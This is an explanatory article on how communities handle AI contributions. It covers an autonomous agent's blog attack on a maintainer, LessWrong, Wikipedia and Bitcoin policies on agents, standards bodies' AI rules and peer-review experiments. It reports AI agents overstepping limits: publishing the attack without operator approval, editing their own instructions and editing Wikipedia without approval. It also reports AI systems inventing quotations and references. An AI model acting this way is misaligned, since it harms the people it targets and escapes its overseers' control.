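The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It was a page of plain English, with none of the elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down" when it was right. It also included a crudely worded rule against being obnoxious, and nothing in it called for attacks on anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

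Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote the post. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target. Nobody has verified the operator's statement, and its writer had a motive to play down their part. Even the version most favorable to the operator reflects badly on them, because they gave a program a public blog, told it to handle disputes without asking, and didn't check what it published.

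MJ Rathbun disputed that this made the operator responsible. In a GitHub comment, it argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But an operator can switch an agent off. Shambaugh had nobody to ask for this until the operator came forward. He then asked, and the agent's account went inactive.

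Shambaugh compared this with another wrong he suffered the same week. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed to him quotations that an AI system had made up. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers left more than 1,300 comments on the site's statement, and they knew whom to be angry with. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working as it should. He called for rules that would make agents identify themselves, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements.

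The companies that make the models can't easily answer for an agent in its operator's place. Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked through the companies' own websites. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched among models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Other agents run on openly available models on personal computers, where the models' developers can't stop them.

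### Approval, a human co-author or exclusion

LessWrong's approach differs from Wikipedia's. Its policy on AI writing includes a section addressed to AI agents. An agent may write and submit a post, but in nearly all cases it must work with a human who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouches for the result. The primary author must be an existing human account. For people who write with AI, the policy suggests a rough minimum of one minute's work per 50 words, which would be 22 minutes for a post as long as MJ Rathbun's. Rathbun's operator denied reading the post before it was published, and TomWikiAssist wrote that Jacobs had not reviewed its edits.

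LessWrong makes one exception, for an agent that has information that is not widely known and believes, after thinking it through, that publishing it will substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. Such an agent may post without a human, even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The moderators had an unusual agent in mind, perhaps the only copy of a system at or beyond the known frontier, whose existence is not public. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator.

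The exception would let a secret system warn the public when the people around it would not. But it also depends on the agent's own judgment when nobody else is checking it. An agent with MJ Rathbun's personality file could sincerely conclude that its grievance mattered to humanity. The exception covers only the right to submit, so moderators could still remove such a post, but they would have to read it first. One commenter on the policy wanted the exception to also cover posts made for the benefit of animals or AI systems. Another thought that "humanity" already covered most of that, because people care about both.

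Some software projects want no changes from autonomous agents. Matplotlib in effect rules them out by requiring a human who understands the code. The volunteers who maintain the Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, a collection of proposed technical standards for Bitcoin, considered a similar policy in August 2026. In *Add AI policy* (2026), jonatack, who drafted it, said that the project did not, for now, want changes "opened or driven by autonomous agents". Another contributor saw no value in a policy and preferred simply to reject bad work. In October jonatack sympathized with that view, added that AI use and quality were changing quickly, and closed the draft without adopting it.

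Rejecting only bad work is attractive because it treats everyone alike, and it would have avoided the main complaint from MJ Rathbun's defenders. But it leaves volunteers with the checking that had already overwhelmed Stack Overflow's moderators. Excluding agents outright lets a maintainer close their submissions unread, though the project loses the good ones too.

Wikipedia's approval process keeps useful programs, but it suits software whose behaviour someone can describe in advance. Jacobs could hardly have said precisely what his agent would do, because he had let it choose the articles. The Bot Approvals Group would not have learned much from a trial about how the agent would handle a different subject a month later, and still less about an agent that can rewrite its own personality file. LessWrong's rule avoids this difficulty because the human co-author checks each post, so nobody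 has to predict the agent's behaviour. The rule also limits the agent to the speed at which its co-author can read and think, which is probably an advantage for a community short of readers.

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has suggested a smaller role for agents. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he ruled out direct editing because "you can't really trust it enough", but thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An editor who followed up a tip would check the story, write the passage and answer for it as usual.

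Any of these rules can fail because an operator never tells the agent about it. During the Bitcoin discussion, a contributor who had used several AI models to research the subject said that people forget to pass a project's policy on to their tools. The contributor proposed putting a short file where coding agents look for instructions, with a rule against publishing anything autonomously. Such a file might have stopped an agent like TomWikiAssist, which accepted, after an administrator blocked it, that it had needed approval. It would be a much weaker safeguard against an agent whose own instructions were not to stand down.

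## How do standards bodies treat AI contributions?

Standards bodies write technical rules that companies follow so that their products are safe and work together. By August 2026 several of them had published positions on AI use in their own work, ranging from letting participants decide for themselves to a complete ban. The IETF was still arguing about whether to adopt a position.

A flaw in a standard can do more damage than a wrong answer on Stack Overflow, because it spreads into every product that follows the standard. It can also end up in law. The IETF's published documents, known as RFCs, bind nobody by themselves, but APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026) points out that many regulations refer to them or rely on them. (APNIC is the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.)

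Participants in standards bodies often have money at stake. An engineer's employer may already sell equipment built on one of two competing designs, and in a body that works by consensus, the chair has to judge whether the engineer's objection is technical or commercial. This was already hard when engineers had to write their own objections, and language models make it harder. Much of the work is also done in English, and the many engineers who learned it as a second language have the best reason to use a model.

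### ISO and IEC: rules for each type of tool

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop standards in committees of experts from many countries. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced version 2.0 of the two bodies' joint rules in June. Under IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, participants may not use AI to substitute for their attendance, their participation or any decision they make in developing a standard. An autonomous agent therefore can't take an expert's place on a committee. An expert also breaks the rule if she uses AI to decide her vote, even if she casts it herself.

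The treatment of other uses depends on who supplied the tool. "Individual tools" are any that participants obtain themselves, including paid subscriptions. ISO's and IEC's national members license some tools for their experts, and the two central secretariats license others.

| Use | Individual tools | Tools from a national member | Tools from ISO or IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating or transcribing committee meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
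| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails, including translation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refining or correcting the text of a draft standard | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft to help people understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer may depend on pilot projects and later decisions by the members.

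These rules are mainly meant to protect copyright and confidential material rather than to judge how well AI writes, so the same model could be acceptable in a licensed tool and forbidden in an unlicensed one. Participants may not put copyrighted or confidential material into unlicensed tools, and a national member that licenses a tool must verify that nobody will train a model on what its experts type. An engineer can use her own chatbot to translate an email to her committee, but she can't paste in the draft clause that the email discusses.

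IEC and ISO list transparency as a principle but do not instruct contributors to label AI-written text. A committee member who receives a well-written objection therefore has to trust that the sender, rather than an AI, did the reasoning.

### W3C: personal choice and second-hand burdening

The W3C's Advisory Board, which advises the organisation's staff on strategy and process, took a looser approach in a March 2026 position statement. According to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*, Hidde de Vries, a self-described AI sceptic, wrote the statement with Elena Lape, who is more optimistic. The board has endorsed it, but W3C and its members have not.

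The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) begins with uses that may be worth the risk. An expert with a coding assistant can quickly build a demonstration or write tests, so a group can look at many examples during a meeting. Models can also correct spelling, which helps an international community, and answer questions about a standard to expose gaps in it. They are good at suggesting names for new features because they have learned from so much human language.

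The board's list of risks is longer. Models may reproduce copyrighted text, leak members' confidential information or introduce subtle errors. They are unlikely to help define something that doesn't exist yet, particularly if the latest discussion took place in meetings or emails they had no access to. W3C groups traditionally have a person take minutes, and the board worries that an automated record would attribute remarks to the wrong people and include too much irrelevant detail. It also cites the models' energy and water use as a drawback.

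When people automate the writing of long arguments, the group may end up with more text that means less, and everyone else has to deal with it. The board calls this "second-hand burdening". Something like this happened in April in W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital credentials. A participant named Christoph had a model review a long thread about AI-generated text and produce a framework for working with AI. He was open about using AI and posted the result with his prompt. Rowat found the document gripping and convincing, but it still left the group with a great deal of work. Rowat counted 24 separate decisions that it asked the group to debate and carry out. Christoph later apologised for spamming the list. Allen (2026), who quotes his message, adds that about 80% of Allen's own time with these tools goes on compressing their output.

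The Advisory Board treats using a model as a personal choice and holds people responsible for their work. It suggests guardrails but does not impose them. Some groups that work on web standards are stricter. In a message quoted by Herman, the Credentials group's chairs said they would keep their existing rule against bots on the mailing list and asked members to help choose interim rules for everything else. All three options they offered would ban AI from the mailing list, but two would allow it in work on specifications if a human reviewed the output. According to Wyman's copy of the message, the chairs saw no reason to read what someone wasn't willing to spend time writing. They also acknowledged that models help the many members who struggle with English. Long proposed a simple label showing how much a model had contributed.

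Another approach is to allow AI-written text but set it apart. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, which governs a shared collection of tests for web browsers, tells people to label such text in discussions and keep it out of the main message, for example in a collapsible section.

### ESTA: a complete ban

ESTA is a trade association that writes standards for entertainment technology such as stage lighting and rigging. Its *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2026), approved on 28 January 2026, bars anyone who votes on a standard, and any member of the public who comments on a draft, from using AI to develop the draft, form or support an opinion on it, or justify a vote. They also may not give a draft or published standard to an AI system "for any purpose whatsoever". ESTA argues that consensus depends on people interpreting and judging the material themselves.

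Taken literally, the policy's definition of AI includes machine translation, and the policy makes no exception for people who need help with English.

ESTA says that compliance rests on trust, but when it suspects AI use, it will ask for an explanation and run a detector over the text. The detector is used to find "AI fingerprints", patterns that ESTA believes positively identify AI output. If ESTA finds them, it dismisses the comment or vote, though the participant can appeal. This process relies heavily on detectors, despite the false positives that Stack Overflow's owner reported in 2023.

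Suppose a rigger thinks a draft allows too much weight on a hoist and asks a chatbot to help word the comment. ESTA's policy is to discard such a comment, whether or not the rigger is right. Under rough consensus as Resnick described it, the group would still have to answer the objection if it was sound. ESTA's rule may save its reviewers time, but it could also make them miss a warning that nobody else gave.

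### The IETF's argument over disclosure

In February 2026, Nick Hilliard started a long debate on the IETF's general list by complaining about pasted-in AI replies. In the message, which Moriarty quoted, he also described the oddly polite emails that followed such replies and either admitted an egregious misunderstanding or denied one. He thought that overcoming the language barrier was a good use of the tools, and he asked whether the IETF had any general guidelines for using them constructively, which it did not.

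Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose AI use in Internet-Drafts, the IETF working documents that may become RFCs, but probably not in emails. Levine (2026) replied that the people whose drafts suffered most from AI would lie about it. Some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others might have an employer who paid a bonus for publishing an RFC. He was willing to ask authors about AI use but wanted the IETF to be ready for false answers.

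Brian Carpenter suggested adding two questions to the IETF's draft submission form: whether the authors had used AI and, if so, whether they had personally verified its output. He saw no shame in answering yes to the first. Cheng Li of Huawei supported disclosure and disliked reading AI-generated documents that no human had checked. Michaelson (2026), whose message quotes both of them, asked what should happen if someone discovered a breach just before publication. If the IETF wanted to delay or reject the document, it would have to define the offence carefully and probably hear appeals.

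The questions still have some use despite Levine's objection. An author who has ticked "no" will find it harder to plead ignorance later, and an honest author gets a chance to explain. One participant in the thread volunteered that his group had used "A LOT of AI" on a draft at a recent hackathon. But the people Levine was worried about would be the least likely to volunteer such information.

Huitema (2026) raised a different problem, that nobody had defined "AI-generated". An author may refine a prompt twenty times until the result is acceptable, or write a draft and have a model improve it one paragraph at a time. Another may start each sentence and accept or reject the model's suggested ending. Huitema's main concerns were copyright and plagiarism, and he preferred to ask about them directly. Carpenter's second question is easier to answer than his first because authors know whether they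 have checked a text, even when they can't say who wrote it.

Carpenter took the idea to the group that sets policy for RFCs. He included guidance on AI in *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026), and in the 4 June version he added a short justification for disclosure and marked it as an open issue. Levine again said asking was fine but a requirement would take far more work than he thought worthwhile any time soon. Carpenter had asked ChatGPT whether readers wanted such disclosure. Levine could not open the link to its answer and said the chatbot was tuned to flatter people anyway, so Carpenter pasted the answer below his signature, labelled as AI content. He was still revising the guidelines on 20 June.

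### A reader and a writer try to agree

Farrell and Feng's draft, last updated on 6 August 2026, covers emails and other discussion, not the text of standards. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, so the draft has no official standing. Its full conclusion is "It's too early to say really," and Farrell doesn't expect it to become an RFC.

Farrell wrote from the reader's side. He recognises AI-written messages by their excessive praise for the previous message, their fondness for words like "seam" and "dimensions", and their stock phrasings. He is more disturbed by their lack of uncertainty. People using these tools seem not to ask what others meant, perhaps because the model's output rests on a guessed meaning, treated as settled. Some messages are enormous, and some arrive sooner than a person could have written them. Farrell argued that a reader who can't tell whether the sender is really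 taking part may as well treat the messages as spam. He conceded that this would stop working if the tools became more common or their output harder to recognise.

Feng said that the AI assistant tends to balance one view against another when drafting in English, so a draft may state a weaker position than Feng holds, and readers would never see the difference. Feng has also built a personal agent called Odyssey, which stores Feng's interests, past positions and usual way of reasoning. The aim is to make its drafts more and more like what Feng would have written alone.

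Farrell and Feng disagreed about whether it would be good overall if AI-assisted messages lost their telltale signs, and they did not record who took which side. Without the signs, readers would no longer dismiss someone like Feng because of a turn of phrase. But readers would also lose a quick way to notice senders who had not thought about the subject at all, and Odyssey could help those senders just as well.

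They did agree that the IETF should write guidelines. Their tentative advice includes letting readers ask senders on the list whether they used AI, as long as they don't ask it as an accusation. Others in the discussion said that a ban wouldn't work, or that newcomers wouldn't know about any policy. One thought the IETF's slow pace and live meetings offered some protection, because it is hard to rely on a model for months without anyone noticing. Later in August, APNIC described opinion as moving over 18 months to two years from a strong presumption against AI, through resignation, towards the view that careful use might help. People who wanted to exclude machine-generated text still clearly disagreed with those who valued it.

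### The four approaches compared

| Body | Who is responsible | What people must disclose | What the body forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | The participant, under the codes of conduct | No specific duty to label AI-written text | Using AI in place of taking part or deciding; using individual tools on drafts |
| W3C Advisory Board | The person behind the work | Nothing, since the guardrails are only suggestions | Nothing, though groups can set stricter rules |
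| ESTA | The person who submits the text | An explanation, if ESTA suspects AI use | Any use of AI in developing standards |
| IETF (August 2026) | The sender, according to participants; no AI policy yet | Nothing yet; Farrell and Feng advise constant transparency | Nothing specific to AI yet |

Of these, only ESTA specifies what happens to a contribution that breaks the rules. ISO and IEC tell participants to report possible misuse to an officer, but their guidance sets no penalty.

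### The argument from non-native speakers

Standards bodies need engineers who know where a design will fail, and some of those engineers can't explain it well in English. One participant in the IETF discussion noted that well-connected people with good English have had an easier time. If a model can express an engineer's objection without changing it, the group gets better information and the engineer gets a fairer hearing. Translation already does this elsewhere. APNIC gives the example of Latin America, where people develop internet policy in Spanish and Portuguese, and outsiders often need an English version to follow it.

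This is a strong argument for letting people use AI to word what they already think. It doesn't support letting AI do the thinking for them, though the resulting email may look the same. ISO and IEC accept the argument for emails, and W3C's Advisory Board counts language help as a benefit, but ESTA's ban makes no exception for language help.

The people who most need the help may also be least able to check it. Feng knows enough English to send a draft back several times. An engineer who knows less might not notice that "this protocol will fail under load" has become "this protocol may face some challenges", and the chair would then weigh a milder objection than the engineer meant to make. Access to the tools is also unequal, and participants told Farrell and Feng that expecting everyone to have the time and money for them could create another barrier.

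Disclosure would at least let a chair ask an engineer what she meant. She could write that she drafted the message in Portuguese and had a model translate it. But APNIC expects that some readers will avoid anything they know was written with AI assistance, even if they miss useful ideas as a result. By disclosing the translation, she could lose readers she would otherwise have kept.

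## What have experiments with AI in peer review found?

Machine-learning conferences have run experiments on AI in peer review, some with thousands of papers. These experiments provide some of the best evidence on how AI affects expert judgment, whereas people in standards bodies argue about AI mostly from experience.

At a large machine-learning conference, reviewers don't know who wrote the papers they assess. Each reviewer writes a report and gives the paper a numerical score, which they may change after the authors reply. A senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs the reports and recommends whether to accept the paper. The conference's chairs then compare the area chairs' recommendations and settle the borderline cases. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 17,886 reviewers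 handled 24,661 papers and the chairs accepted about 27%.

An AI system can advise a reviewer who still writes the report, add its own report labelled as AI-written, or secretly write the report a reviewer was supposed to write. Conferences have run large trials of the first two. Secret replacement is harder to study, and most of what we know about it comes from researchers who ran AI-text detectors over finished reviews.

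### Why agreement with human reviewers is a weak test

People often disagree about which papers to accept, which makes it hard to test an AI reviewer by checking whether it reaches the same verdicts as they do. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI system that copied one committee perfectly would therefore have looked mediocre when judged against the other.

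Discussion among the reviewers did little to bring the two committees closer to agreement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that in 2021 the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Scores from reviewers of the same submission do move towards each other. In one analysis that the 2026 paper cites, 62.8% of reviewers who had scored a submission below its average raised their score after the authors replied, compared with 20.2% of those who had scored it above the average. So reviewers who have read one another's reports may end up agreeing with each other without getting any closer to what a second committee would decide.

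Matching verdicts also don't reveal the reasons behind them. Two reviewers may both recommend rejection, one because the proof is wrong and the other because he misread a table. In the more informative studies, experts check individual criticisms, or researchers plant errors in papers and count how many a reviewer finds.

### Advising the reviewer

In autumn 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran a large trial of AI advice for reviewers of papers submitted to its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that read each new review alongside the paper and sent comments to the reviewer about an hour later. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but did not suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and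 neither the authors nor the area chairs saw them.

The system ran five copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two wrote comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked comments that, for example, only repeated what the reviewer had written. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get comments. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system sent comments on 18,946 of the reviews in the feedback group, and most of the others needed none.

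Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, who received none. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were good enough to need no comments, but that can't explain such a large gap. Reviewers who revised added about 80 words on average.

One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was better because the paper did not already answer it, but answering it may have required the authors to run another experiment.

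Thakkar and colleagues showed two AI researchers the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, and most reviewers who got advice changed nothing. The result shows that a review usually reads better when its writer follows the advice, but not how much the average review improved. Length may also have influenced their preference, because an earlier NeurIPS experiment, cited by Kim, Deng and colleagues, found that evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

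The advice had little effect on verdicts. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who got feedback changed a score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, also not a significant difference. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence of how the advice affected reviewers' behaviour. It can't show whether reviewers found more real flaws, since the system was never meant to help them do that.

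ICML's 2026 trial tested two rules for reviewers. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors who accepted either rule had submitted 16,877 papers, and the organisers moved a random tenth of them to the ban.

The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where AI was allowed, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because of the length. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to one rule or the other and compared their reviews of the same papers. The area chairs' ratings did not differ between these two groups.

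But many reviewers did not follow the rules. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule said they had used one in a way the rule prohibited. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught breaking the rules. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, a detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. The trial therefore compared reviewers who used AI a lot with reviewers who used it somewhat less. It is good evidence of what a ban achieves at such a conference, but much weaker evidence of how AI affects reviews.

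### Adding a labelled AI review

At its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the system on OpenAI's GPT-5 and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system examined each paper in separate stages, using code to test the mathematics and a search tool to find related work, then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, and OpenAI covered the cost as a sponsor.

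The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Area chairs could read them when making decisions, and authors whose papers reached the second round could reply to them.

Authors, reviewers and chairs filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each rating a single review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews got higher average ratings than human ones on six of nine questions. They scored 0.67 points higher on identifying technical errors, 0.61 higher on raising points the reader had not considered and 0.48 higher on thoroughness. They scored 0.38 points worse on overemphasising minor issues, and respondents thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors.

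Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. In written comments, people praised the AI reviews for spotting technical mistakes and suggesting specific revisions, but complained that the AI judged novelty and importance badly and misread some equations and tables. Many also found the reviews too long. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, also found that GPT-5's reviews were more than twice as long as human reviews and listed about ten weaknesses on average, compared with between five and six in human reviews.

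These are the opinions of people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews came from AI. The authors among them liked the AI reviews most, and they had less reason to resent a review that couldn't recommend rejection. Every paper in the pilot got an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether these reviews led to better decisions. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

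Biswas and colleagues tested the system more directly by planting 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% when the same model wrote a review from one simple prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in proofs, equations and the like, but only 45% of those about a paper's significance, which supports the complaint about novelty and importance. Planting errors lets researchers know what a review should catch. But a language model made the errors and another judged whether each review had caught them, and real mistakes may be harder to find than artificial ones.

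No human reviewers took that test, and they might not have done well. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews pointed out a flaw that researchers had inserted.

In the most careful comparison of human and AI criticisms, Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the papers' fields and spent 469 hours rating the criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The AI reviewers could read the papers' supplementary files and code and search the web.

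| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The scientists traced most of the AI reviewers' wrong criticisms to not knowing a subfield's practices, losing track of details across long papers and their supplements, and treating small issues as serious.

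The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and made about four, while human reviewers made about nine. Such a limit encourages reviewers to leave out weaker points, which may have raised the AI reviewers' averages. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on its significance. All 82 papers were good enough to be published eventually, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that shouldn't be published.

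About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct, so an editor would probably learn something by adding an AI review. Replacing the human reviewers, though, would lose many of their criticisms. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

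Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI as both author and reviewer. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) reports that AI systems did much of the work on the 253 complete submissions, usually with human co-authors. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed every paper under identical instructions. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini.

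Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest AI scores, without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. The AI reviewers caught some plain contradictions, such as a statistic with one value in the text and another in a table. Because the experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had liked, we can't tell from the conference how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

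The AI authors also made mistakes that a human co-author should have caught. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. This problem is avoidable, since Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in a sample of AAAI's AI reviews and found one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

### Secretly replacing the reviewer

In November 2025, authors who had submitted papers to ICLR 2026 began complaining about reviews that seemed to come from a chatbot. One said that a reviewer had asked 40 AI-generated questions. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, ran it on all the conference's reviews, which are public. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half showed some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to use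 language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, but having one write the whole review could violate its code of ethics.

Pangram's software sorts each review into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The company tested it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It classed none of those as fully AI-generated and about one in a thousand as lightly edited by AI. If those error rates still hold, purely human reviews can't account for much of the 21%. But the test couldn't show how the software classes reviews that a person wrote and an AI system then heavily reworded, because there were hardly any in 2022. Some of the 15,899 may be reviews of that kind.

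*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-written. Pangram, an AI-text detector, labelled 86% of them fully AI-generated and 3% fully human. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the authors who made the accusations may have noticed the same stylistic features as Pangram, or used it themselves.

Even an accurate detector couldn't show who had judged the paper. A reviewer might read it closely, decide what was wrong and have an AI system write the report, much as Feng does with emails to the IETF. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and Emi argued from this that many reviewers were handing over the judgment too. If people had used AI only for wording, he reasoned, the average scores should have been the same. But this assumes that reviewers who used AI were otherwise similar to those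 who didn't. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an estimate that AI-modified text was more common in reviews by people who reported low confidence. Unsure reviewers might well be more likely both to use AI and to avoid giving low scores.

In an earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how AI-assisted reviews affect decisions. They ran a different detector, GPTZero, on the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, then subtracted its false positive rate, which they estimated from reviews written before ChatGPT. By this method, at least 15.8% of the reviews had AI assistance. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

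To estimate the effect on acceptance, Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose other reviews averaged between 5 and 6 out of 10. The matching did not account for differences between reviewers, so if generous reviewers were more likely to use AI, some of the estimated effect would be due to their generosity.

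ICML's randomised trial avoids that problem and found no effect on scores, but it doesn't refute the ICLR result. Scores in AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 were about 0.14 points higher on average. ICML's ban increased the share of human-written reviews by only about 13 percentage points among randomly assigned reviewers. If AI had the same effect on each review at ICML, the average score would have moved by about 0.02 points, too little for the trial to detect.

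*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a larger study of past reviews by Sharma, Joachims and Dean, supports the idea that AI-assisted reviews are lenient. It analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and found that reviews with signs of AI use were kinder to weaker papers than other reviews were. When the researchers had AI systems write complete reviews, the ratings fell within a narrower range and did not distinguish good papers from bad ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points to the study's finding that, at the same reviewer scores, area chairs' summaries were more likely to recommend acceptance if they showed signs of AI use. This may matter more than lenient reviews, because a paper has several reviewers, who can correct one another, but usually only one such summary.

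### Leniency depends on the model

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that language models gave systematically higher ratings than human reviewers. The models differed greatly in how much they praised papers. Phrases like "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by humans.

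Newer models may be much stricter reviewers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini, giving both versions of each model the same submissions. The later Opus's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower on 183 randomly chosen papers, and the later Gemini's was 53 points lower on 60. Rerunning the same model changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance can't explain the drop. The drop also remained when the prompt was changed.

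The study doesn't establish which versions were right, since a strict reviewer can be as undiscriminating as a lenient one. But it means that findings from 2024 and 2025 that AI reviewers are lenient may not apply to the models of late 2026. A conference that used AI scores and upgraded its model between rounds could reject papers that it would have accepted a month earlier. AAAI avoided this risk by leaving scores out of its AI reviews.

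### AI reviewers resemble one another

In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of the pairs compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3%. The AI reviewers came from three competing companies, so a conference can't easily get independent opinions by using models from different companies. A human reviewer's criticisms overlapped with an AI reviewer's about as much as with another human's, so a single AI reviewer only slightly reduces the variety of criticisms. Variety suffers more when several reviewers of the same paper use AI, and at ICLR 2026 they could do so without knowing about one another.

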